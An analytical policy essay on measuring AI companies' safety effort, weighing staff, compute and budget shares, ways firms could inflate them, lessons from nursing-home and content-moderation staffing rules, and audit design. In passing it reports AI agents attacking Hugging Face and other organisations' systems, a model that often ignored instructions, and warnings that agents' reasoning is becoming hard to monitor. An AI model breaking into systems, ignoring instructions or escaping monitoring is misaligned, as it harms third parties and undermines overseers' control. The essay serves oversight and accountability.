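For compute, researchers have at least proposed a rule. Dean and Larsen would count computing as capabilities if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. Similarly, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would much rather misclassify a harmless project as capabilities than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They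 also want a definition that holds up when companies reframe projects to avoid the label, and that experts would mostly apply the same way.

Both proposals are strict because they are meant to slow AI development by limiting the computing that goes to capabilities. Westover and Sheffield note that classifying all of a company's work as capabilities would meet their conditions, but they reject this because it would leave no protected computing for safety research. When used to judge a company's safety effort, this kind of rule gives only a minimum, since a company with a large programme of dual-purpose safety research would appear to do almost no safety research.

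The rule also works poorly for staff. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to limit computing. But someone who spends a month working out how a model might escape its controls may use almost no GPUs and still contribute more to safety than a large automated test. A staff count would include that person, whose work would barely show up in a compute count.

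Compute is easier to divide between safety and capabilities than staff are. An interpretability engineer who works with the pre-training team may run one experiment to study a model's internal workings and another to improve its training data. An accountant could split the engineer's salary in the same proportions, but would have to rely on the computing records or the engineer's own estimate.

### Raising a figure for the reporting date

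A headcount covers a single day, so a company could inflate it temporarily. If a campaign announced that it would compare companies on 31 December, a company could move 50 engineers to safety in early December and move them back in January. Anthropic's temporary transfer of about 150 product engineers was unrelated to any reporting date, but it shows that a company can move that many people and return them within months. Such a transfer stops the engineers' projects, though, and they need time to become useful in their new roles.

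Compute can be reallocated much faster than staff. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of GPUs allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

These percentages are enough to work out the shares. If Astra-class work used *A* units beforehand and other models used *B*, then:

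0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

This makes *B* about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models therefore went from roughly 25% of the analysed computing to 11% in a week, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI was complying with its own safety restrictions, and nothing suggests that the freed GPUs went to safety research. But if a company can redirect 15% of its computing in a week for good reasons, it could also do so to improve a figure it was about to publish.

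So the length of the reporting period matters a lot. Suppose a company gives safety 3% of its research compute for 51 weeks and 30% in the week it reports on. The reported figure is ten times the usual level, but the average for the year is 3.5%. Anthropic's 6% comes from one week in July and was published two months later. Nothing suggests that the company picked a flattering week, but one week's figure can't establish what was normal for the year. According to Mint, Anthropic plans to publish these metrics regularly, which would help if each report covered the whole period since the last one. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies disclose every two weeks, with each disclosure covering the full two weeks, so a company would have to keep up any manipulation continuously.

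Budgets are the hardest to change for a single date, because accounts cover a quarter or a year. A company could still inflate its safety share by signing a large contract for safety research in December, or by booking the whole cost of a shared computing cluster to safety in the year of a campaign. An annual average of full-time-equivalent staff would be about as hard to distort as an annual budget, but nearly all published staff figures are snapshots.

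### What outsiders can see, and how much it tells them

Staff share is the only one of the three measures that outsiders can estimate without the company's help. Glass.ai's count was rough, but anyone with a LinkedIn account could try to improve on it. There is no similar public record of how companies use their compute. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre, but not whether its machines are testing a model for dangerous knowledge or training its successor.

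Anthropic, at least, seems more willing to publish compute figures than safety headcounts. It gave Olson no safety headcount in March 2026 but volunteered a compute share that September. The compute figure may have been easier to produce, since computers already log their jobs, while someone would have to classify thousands of employees. Still, Anthropic chose which figure to release, when, and under what definition.

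Outside checks may eventually make compute the better-documented measure. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will monitor the metrics in its September post. Dean and Larsen would require much more. Companies would record every computing job, including its owner, chip type, code and data. A third party would audit the totals, and the company would publish the conversion rates it used to add up different chips.

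Those conversion rates could change a safety share considerably. If safety researchers use 10,000 hours on older chips and capabilities researchers use 90,000 hours on chips that are two and a half times as powerful, safety gets 10% of the computing measured in hours but 4.3% after adjusting for power. A company that passes its old hardware to the safety team could truthfully advertise the 10% figure.

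Dean and Larsen also want companies to describe a random sample of the projects they classify as non-capabilities, perhaps 30 at a time, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing classified as non-capabilities was really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, falling to about 45% if the share was 2%. Readers could recognise the misclassification only if the descriptions were honest and detailed enough.

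Dean and Larsen expect an error of around 6% at best, with extra safeguards, when a company is trying hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, because their example of slowing AI down cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, a change far larger than the error. It may not be accurate enough for judging safety effort. If the error means six percentage points of all compute, it is about as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

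Even an accurate share may reveal little about how good the safety work is. A staff share counts a new graduate and an experienced research leader equally. A compute share can rise through waste, since a badly written experiment uses more GPU time than an efficient one, and it falls when a safety researcher finds a way to run the same test with half the compute. A budget share reflects quality slightly better, because experienced people cost more. But if rival companies bid up the pay of alignment researchers, the budget share rises even though the same people are doing the same work.

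The measures are more useful together than separately, because a company that inflates one may leave the others unchanged. Suppose a company moves 100 training engineers into its safety count. If its computing records list the owner of each job, as Dean and Larsen propose, an auditor could look up what those engineers have been running. If most of their jobs are still ordinary training runs, the company has probably relabeled the engineers without changing their work. The same comparison could reveal a safety team that appears in the headcount but has no computing to use, which is roughly what Kahn's sources described at OpenAI. It wouldn't help much with policy staff and others whose work needs few GPUs.

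| Test | Staff share | Compute share | Budget share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How cheap is relabelling? | Cheap for estimates of working time, harder for named people | Cheap, because one large job can shift the figure | Cheap for shared costs, as InnoCom showed | A count of named people is the hardest to inflate quietly, because each of them knows what they really do |
| Can it handle dual-purpose work? | Poorly, since each person usually falls in one category | Better, since a company can classify each job | Only by borrowing the staff or compute rule | Compute does best, but a strict rule will understate safety work |
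| Can outsiders see it? | Roughly, from public profiles and papers | Only if the company publishes it | Only if the company adds a safety line to its accounts | Staff does best for now, and audited compute disclosures could overtake it |
| Can a company raise it for a reporting date? | Yes, within weeks, at some cost to other projects | Yes, within days | With difficulty, because accounts cover a longer period | Budgets are the safest, and averaging over a year would remove most of the problem for the other two |
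| Does it reflect quality? | No, it ignores skill and seniority | No, and inefficient work raises it | Slightly, through pay | None is adequate, and rising salaries can distort even the budget share |

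## Whether more safety staff means a safer company

A campaign for more safety staff assumes that hiring them makes a company safer. If so, companies with larger safety teams should publish more safety research, get better ratings from outside experts and stop dangerous releases more often. The evidence on each is thin, and AI agents that do research are making headcounts harder to interpret.

### What published papers show about staffing

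Papers are the easiest product of safety staff to count. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney (2024) looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. He included research meant to make large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely. He sorted 80 papers into nine approaches and listed two more that academics and civil society groups had begun to explore but none of the companies' papers covered.

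IAPS's web summary, also titled *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, gives 61 papers instead of 80. The companies and dates are the same, so the difference must come from how the institute searched or which papers it included. IAPS does not appear to have extended the survey beyond July 2024, so the figures are out of date.

To get from papers to people, an outsider also needs to know how many authors each paper has and how many papers each researcher signs:

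researchers = (papers per year × average authors per paper) ÷ papers per researcher per year

Suppose a company publishes 12 safety papers a year with ten authors each, all of them employees. That makes 120 authorships. The company has 30 safety researchers if each co-authors four of the papers, and 60 if each co-authors two.

The real figures are just as uncertain. Eighty papers in 31 months is about 31 a year, and 61 is about 24. By Aschenbrenner's guesses from March 2023, near the middle of the period, 37 to 57 people did narrow safety work at the three companies. The rate is therefore between 0.4 and 0.8 papers per person per year, so estimating staff from paper counts could give an answer that is wrong by a factor of two.

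It can also be unclear which company should get credit for safety research. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. According to Hindustan Times, they did this before joining OpenAI and worked with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Someone keeping a tally could credit the paper to all four companies or to none. OpenAI later hired both lead authors, and had fired them by October 2026.

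Publication policy matters too. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites a Wired report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left in frustration. That dispute was about economics, but a safety team could also keep all its staff and publish less. Staff who build misuse filters or protect a company's systems may never publish.

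Papers are more useful for finding neglected subjects. Delaney found no company paper specifically about multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact), although DeepMind had published on such interactions in general. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. The gap in 2024 would have given a campaigner a better question to ask than any total headcount could, though it doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI was working on the problem by 2026.

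### Safety grades beside staff counts

The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using evidence up to 3 June. None of the indicators is a headcount or a staffing ratio. The institute's questionnaire for companies may collect some information about staff, since it has nine questions under "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams".

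The size of a company's safety staff can still influence its grade in the index, because each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence within an area. The index recommends that xAI build a substantial safety team and reports no evidence that it has a meaningful one. One indicator also tracks published research on extreme risks, so a large research team can raise its company's grade by publishing.

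McAleese's 2025 counts are the best to compare with the grades, because Glass.ai's newer count gives a separate figure only for Anthropic. The last column below covers existential safety, which is how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | McAleese's technical safety FTEs, 2025 | Future of Life Institute overall grade and score, July 2026 | Existential safety grade |
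|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | C (2.01) | D |
| OpenAI | 15 | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Meta | 5 | D+ (1.32) | F |
| xAI | Not listed | F (0.65) | F |

The four companies with a staff figure rank in the same order by staff as by overall score, except that Google DeepMind and OpenAI change places. This is weak support for the metric, because four companies can be ranked in only 24 ways. Four of those 24 match McAleese's staff order at least this well by Spearman's rank correlation, the standard measure of agreement between rankings. If staff numbers had nothing to do with scores, chance would still produce a match this good one time in six.

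The match also depends on how large Google DeepMind's team is. If the reader who put it above 40 was right, the company moves to the top of the staff ranking, and a match as good as the resulting one would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

xAI's absence from McAleese's table doesn't mean it has no safety staff, so the table doesn't justify ranking it last. Doing so would lower the probability of a chance match to one in 24, which many researchers would accept as statistically significant. The table also ranks companies by number of safety staff, while the campaign metric is a ratio of safety to capabilities staff, which no source gives for any single company.

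Even accurate counts for all nine companies wouldn't show that more safety staff make a company safer. A company that publishes a lot makes its safety researchers easier for McAleese to find and also gives the index's experts more work to credit. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Wealth could also raise both the headcount and the score, since a rich company can afford a large safety team and extensive outside testing.

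The grades mostly measure what companies do about safety, which may differ from how safe they are. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades, both disclosed in the same summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures don't prove the grades wrong, because more capable models can do more damage and a company with more people looking for incidents will probably find more of them. A count of reported incidents would therefore be a poor substitute for the grades.

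### Whether safety staff can delay a release

Hiring more safety staff does not give them the power to stop a launch when they find a serious problem. In 2025 OpenAI placed all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. The institute also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

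A simple formula shows how much authority matters:

dangerous releases stopped = dangerous releases planned × chance that staff find the danger × chance that the finding stops the release

Suppose two companies each plan ten dangerous releases. The larger one has 200 safety staff, who find the danger nine times out of ten, but its managers act on only one finding in ten, so it stops 0.9 releases on average. The smaller one has 20 safety staff, who find the danger only half the time. But they can delay a launch themselves and do so for eight findings in ten, so the company stops four releases on average.

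Even if the larger company doubled its team and found every danger, it would stop only one release. It would stop about seven if it kept the same 200 people and gave them the smaller company's authority. But staff with a veto also need time to test models, or they would find no dangers to act on. The formula also covers only release decisions, and a large team that builds good misuse filters can reduce harm without delaying a release.

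Most public evidence about safety staff's authority comes from people who have left. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had led alignment at OpenAI, said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, writing in his letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026).

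Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, and his warning covered crises beyond AI. His letter suggests that even the head of a safety team at Anthropic felt pressure to compromise, but it doesn't show that anyone overruled his team on a particular decision.

David Robinson criticized OpenAI in more detail. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to the Atlantic essay quoted by thezvi. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes a passage in which he wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He blamed a culture that was too confident it could solve problems as they arose.

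Robinson also gave two reasons why more safety staff might not be enough. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. A company could double its safety team and still lack that expertise. Joshua Achiam, who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, agreed that safety practices from other fields weren't well enough established in AI. Robinson also said on The Ezra Klein Show that the trouble with alignment was that "we don't know how" to do it, not a lack of resources or effort.

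OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI had recently cancelled the release of a version of Astra that was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Like the August training pause, the cancellation doesn't show whether the safety staff could have stopped the release themselves.

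People who resign publicly are also an unusual sample. Staff who are content with the safety work at Anthropic have little reason to write an open letter about it, and unhappy staff at OpenAI may keep quiet to protect their jobs. These accounts are good evidence that some senior safety staff felt they had too little influence, but not of how common that feeling was.

### The dismissals of October 2026

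The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed at the start of October had influence inside the company and could make their case to people near the top, but those people made the decisions. Before he was fired, Balesni discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times. It called on AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak argued internally that METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack, wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, who ran research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders, and the company allowed a limited inquiry.

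Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that inquiry. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

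OpenAI gives a different account. It had been investigating a leak about the design of its models, and its security staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher on Signal. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The company told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. All three deny sharing confidential information.

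Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not made public what information it says the researchers mishandled. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups, though he has an interest in saying so.

In an open letter, the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to stay open to discussion with outside safety researchers. An internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed and did not fire people for raising concerns. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI would say that whether or not it meant it. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Publishing such rules would be more convincing than the memo, since employees could hold the company to them.

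*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), however, describes a small group of elite researchers with great influence over company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised, and employees say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI says its policy positions are based on what it sees in its own technology.

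These researchers have influence because they are very hard to replace. Some of them presumably build models, so a safety-to-capabilities ratio would count them as capabilities staff. The same may be true of many who signed the summer's petition to slow AI development. Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. They outnumbered the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found at four companies by nearly four to one. Unless Glass.ai missed most of the safety staff, many signatories must have had other jobs.

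### How AI agents change the ratio

A staff ratio also counts only people, while AI agents do a growing share of the work. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 AI agents on its main internal research platform, and said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. In a study published that month by Chen Yueh-Han and others, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were given. So agents can do at least some safety research as well as capabilities research.

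Suppose each safety researcher also directs agents that do as much work as *a* people, and each capabilities researcher directs agents that do as much as *b* people. Then:

ratio of work done = (safety staff × (1 + *a*)) ÷ (capabilities staff × (1 + *b*))

The result matches the headcount ratio only if *a* and *b* are equal. If agents at the invented firm add one person's work for each of its 60 alignment researchers and three people's work for each of its 540 capabilities researchers, the firm does 120 people's worth of safety work and 2,160 people's worth of capabilities work. The ratio of work done is then 1:18, although the headcount ratio is still 1:9.

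Agents can also replace people, which changes the headcount while the work stays the same.

| What happens at the invented firm | Headcount ratio | Ratio of work done |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1:9 | 1:9 |
| Agents add three people's work per capabilities researcher and one per safety researcher | 1:9 | 1:18 |
| Agents add three people's work per safety researcher and one per capabilities researcher | 1:9 | 1:4.5 |
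| Agents take over the work of 270 capabilities researchers, who move to sales | 1:4.5 | 1:9 |
| Agents take over the work of 30 safety researchers, who leave | 1:18 | 1:9 |

In the fourth row, a campaign that counted only staff would praise the firm for doubling its ratio, although the firm does as much capabilities work as before. In the fifth row, the same campaign would accuse the firm of halving its safety effort.

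Counting agents as staff wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would come to five or six per employee, but one agent may run for a minute and another for a week. A company can also start a thousand more in an afternoon, so a ratio that included agents would be even easier to inflate than one based on estimates of working time. The amount of compute agents use would be a better guide to how much they do, which is one reason to read a staff ratio alongside figures such as the 6% of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety in July.

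Human staff arguably still matter, perhaps more than before. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck in its work. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If a project takes ten weeks and one of them is human review, it would still take a week even if agents finished everything else instantly. When agents produce ten times as many results, a safety team with the same number of reviewers has to work faster, check less of each result or let a backlog build up.

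People also choose what the agents work on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000 while humans still set the direction of research. Each person would direct as much work as a thousand people do now, so whether five or ten of them worked on safety would matter a great deal. The result from Chen Yueh-Han's study is consistent with this, because somebody had already identified its ten failures. Automated researchers that can fix a known fault may still miss one that nobody has thought to look for.

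If this argument is right, the safety headcount worth asking for would include only the people who decide what safety agents investigate and those who check the results. It would be reported with how much agent work each of them has to check. The number of agents one person can check also depends on how readable the agents' reasoning is, and Korbak had been warning OpenAI for months that it was losing the ability to monitor that reasoning, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). If a company let agents review one another's work, its safety headcount could stay the same while people checked less and less of what the agents did.

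## Staff reporting rules in other industries, and how a demand on AI companies could be checked

Governments already require nursing homes, hospitals and social media platforms to report how many people do certain jobs, or to employ a minimum number. Like AI companies, these employers have reasons to make their staffing look generous, so their response to these rules gives some idea of how AI companies would report their safety staff.

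### Payroll checks on nursing homes

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, has given nursing homes star ratings since 2008, based partly on staffing. For the first ten years, the homes supplied their own staffing figures for the two weeks before an inspection, and nobody verified them. A Kaiser Health News investigation published by California Healthline reports that homes sometimes guessed when an inspection was coming and could bring in extra staff. Barbara Bowers of the University of Wisconsin-Madison's nursing school says in WPR's *Nursing home staffing varies greatly Wisconsin across country* that homes sometimes misreported deliberately, but that many just didn't keep track.

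The Center for Public Integrity's *Analysis shows widespread discrepancies in staffing levels reported by nursing homes* found signs of the problem by comparing what homes reported on Medicare's public website with their federal financial documents. One home, Chenal Heights, reported on the website that its residents got about 11 minutes of registered nurse care a day in 2012, but its financial documents gave a much lower figure. The analysis found similar gaps across the country.

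A 2010 law required nursing homes to submit daily payroll records, which Medicare has used in its ratings since April 2018 (VUMC News, *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, 2019). Kaiser Health News compared the old and new figures for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll data. The average decrease was 12%. Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt examined a year of payroll records from 15,399 homes and also found that 70% had reported more direct-care staff under the old system (McKnight's, *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*). The gap was widest at for-profit homes.

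Medicare discouraged the comparison because the two methods cover different periods and record hours differently. An industry representative likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. David Grabowski, a co-author of the Harvard and Vanderbilt study, thought the comparison was fair, since Medicare used both sets of figures for the same ratings. The 12% includes poor record-keeping, changes in the rules and real extra staff who were there only for the inspection, as well as lying, so it doesn't measure lying alone.

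A 12% error would affect an AI company's reported safety share less than the choice of definition. If the company reported 10%, the true share would be 8.8%, whereas the invented firm with 5,000 employees could truthfully report anything from 1.2% to 10%. But AI companies' unaudited figures could be wrong by much more than 12%, because safety researchers have no equivalent of a registered nurse's licence, which an inspector can look up.

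Even with payroll reporting, the star ratings used average staffing, which hid bad days. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and 38% lower for registered nurses. At one home in New York State with a good staffing rating, an aide looked after eight residents on the best-staffed days and 18 on the worst. The homes also still reported their own staffing. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, noted in a study of 2018 data that Medicare did not use the figures to enforce its daily staffing minimums.

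Even accurate payroll data can mislead if the rule for which staff count is too narrow. Medicare added staff turnover to its ratings in 2022, but it counts only people who work at least 120 hours in their first 90 days. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* that this rule left out 45% of nursing hires by 2022–2023. When they counted everyone, only 30% of homes stayed in the same tenth of the turnover ranking. The study doesn't show that homes were trying to escape the measure, and including short-term staff made the measure no better at predicting residents' health. For AI companies, a similar threshold would decide whether fellows on short contracts count, which could change which of two companies ranks higher.

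### Minimum numbers of nurses

In 2004, California began limiting the number of patients per hospital nurse, and by 2005 the limit on ordinary medical and surgical wards was five. Licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, could fill up to half of the nursing posts. Critics feared that hospitals would meet the rule by hiring them instead of registered nurses. In a 2011 Health Affairs paper, Matthew McHugh and colleagues found that the mix of qualifications did not get worse, and that hospitals provided about half an hour more nursing per patient per day than they would have without the law.

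The evidence on patients is less clear. In 2010 Linda Aiken and colleagues compared California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania and found fewer deaths where nurses had fewer patients. But well-run hospitals may both hire more nurses and do other things that save lives. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) compared California hospitals that the law forced to change with those that already complied. Staffing improved at the first group, but patient safety did not improve more there than at the second. This comparison is a better test of the law, and it gives reason to doubt that a staffing minimum would make an AI company safer.

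Nursing homes responded to minimum staffing standards by hiring less qualified people. California and Ohio set a minimum number of nursing hours per resident but treated all direct-care staff alike. Min Chen and David Grabowski found in a 2015 Health Economics article that total nursing hours rose by about 5%, but homes used more aides relative to professional nurses and cut staff the rules didn't count, such as cleaners and kitchen workers. Some measures of care improved anyway. An AI company required to meet a minimum safety headcount could similarly hire junior analysts instead of experienced researchers, and cut the engineers who maintain the researchers' tools.

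Employers can also ask for exemptions. When California raised its nursing-home minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours per resident per day in 2018, an advocate for residents estimated that at least half of the state's homes planned to apply for waivers. The industry said there weren't enough workers to hire. AI companies could say the same about alignment researchers, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2023 good ones were scarce.

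### Counts of content moderators

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42 requires them to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and those people's qualifications and training. This breakdown would show if a platform had thousands of moderators but hardly any who read Estonian. Adding up the languages can overstate the total, however, because someone who moderates in both French and Dutch may be counted under each. The platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit.

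In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner used a legal notice to obtain staff figures from X. In January 2024 the regulator reported that X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55, an 80% drop that could not be seen in the overall figure, and moderators employed directly by X fell from 107 to 51. The regulator could also punish companies that did not answer fully. In October 2023 it fined X A$610,500 for failing to respond fully to an earlier notice about child sexual abuse material.

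Meta's best-known figure was voluntary and much harder to interpret. In 2021 the company, then called Facebook, said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security. About 15,000 of them were content reviewers, many of whom worked for outside contractors. Facebook had about 68,000 employees at the time, so a reader could wrongly conclude that nearly 60% of them worked on safety. Meta did not break down the other 25,000 by task, so outsiders could not tell how many were engineers, security guards or lawyers.

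X's figures were more useful than Meta's because a regulator chose the categories and asked for the same ones at two dates. A single large total volunteered by an AI company would be less useful, just as Meta's was, even if it were accurate.

### What campaigns have asked of AI companies

Campaigners often quote safety headcounts, but no prominent group appears to have formally asked an AI company to reach a particular staffing ratio. PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, mostly presses companies to keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. It has also recommended that xAI build a substantial safety team, which is closer to a staffing demand, but it didn't specify a size.

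Employees have also mostly asked for other things. In their July 2026 letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants "stronger safeguards" and that some AI workers have urged executives to pause development until these exist. In proposals about AI, shareholders at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have asked for reports on risks such as misinformation.

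The best-known demand for a fixed share of resources is still the call by Bengio, Hinton and others to spend a third of research budgets on safety, but it doesn't set a staffing level.

So far, people have used the staff ratio mainly as evidence that companies have the wrong priorities. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites a documentary, *The AI Doc*, for the claim that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. That is about 1 to 100, three times as favourable to safety as Aschenbrenner's 1 to 300. The film's safety figure is also barely half the 373 people Glass.ai found at just four companies, so the film must be using a narrower definition or an older count. These differences barely affect the general point that safety staff are a small minority, but they would be a serious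 problem in a demand, because a company could pick whichever definition it already satisfied.

### The parts of a checkable demand

A campaign could ask each company to publish, each year, the average number of full-time equivalents who worked on a fixed list of safety tasks, as a share of all research and engineering staff. An outside auditor would check the figure. Each part of this request is meant to block a particular way of improving the figure without doing more safety work.

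| What the company would do | How it could get round this | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Define safety staff by task | Add "safety" to the job descriptions of people who train models | A public list of tasks with examples, and interviews about recent work |
| State the total | Move capabilities staff to a contractor or subsidiary | Including contractors and subsidiaries in both numbers |
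| Average FTEs over a year | Raise its estimate of part-time safety work | Reporting full-time and part-time safety staff separately |
| Restate old figures after a reorganisation | Change the definition so often that no two years match | Publishing at least one year under both definitions |
| Give an auditor payroll and team lists | Choose which employees the auditor meets | Letting the auditor draw a random sample |

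The company could list work that improves both safety and capabilities separately, so that readers who disagree about how to classify it can still use the data. It should also report technical safety research separately from security and policy. Otherwise, it could replace 20 alignment researchers with 20 security guards for its data centres and report the same number of safety staff.

Nursing homes' payroll reports include contract staff and mark them as such, so researchers can see how heavily a home relies on them. An AI company could likewise report the staff of outside firms who write its training tasks or label its data, and mark them as contractors.

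Averaging over the year makes temporary transfers much less useful for raising the reported share of safety staff. Suppose the invented firm, with 60 alignment researchers among 600 researchers, moves 50 capabilities researchers to alignment for December only. A count on 31 December gives 110 out of 600, or 18.3%. The average for the year is about 64, or 10.7%. An average can still hide a bad period, as it did with weekends at nursing homes, so the company should also publish the figure for its lowest month. At an AI company, the month before a major release would be the most important one to check.

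The rule on reorganisations deals with changes made in good faith that can still confuse readers. Suppose the same firm decides in its second year that 40 researchers who test product reliability are safety staff. Its safety share rises from 10% to 16.7%, though nobody has changed jobs. If it recalculates the first year the same way, both years show 16.7% and the apparent growth disappears.

The auditor would need more than payroll records and team lists, which show whom a company pays and who manages them, but not what they did last month. Interviews can fill that gap without taking long. Suppose the firm claims 300 safety staff under a broad definition, but 15 of them don't meet it. If the auditor picks 60 of the 300 at random, there is about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 15. Removing all 15 would lower the firm's safety share of its 5,000 employees only from 6% to 5.7%,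 so a sample of this size would usually detect even errors too small to matter. This assumes that people tell the auditor the truth, which they are more likely to do if no manager is in the room.

Reported staffing can also be checked against spending. *The Relationship Between Reported Staffing and Expenditures in Nursing Homes* (Sharma, Konetzka and Smieliauskas, 2017) compared the two before and after star ratings began, reasoning that a home can't actually add staff without spending more on them. An auditor could do the same with an AI company's safety payroll. If the company reports 100 more safety researchers but spends no more on their pay, it should have to explain the mismatch.

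### Whether embedded evaluators could do the audit

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic has gone further towards providing it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

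Payroll isn't on that list of exclusions, but a risk assessment team wouldn't normally see it, so METR would probably need separate permission. The publishing terms are fairly good for a staffing audit. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. The audit would still be useless if the headcount itself were redacted, and important findings have been redacted before. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was published without some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

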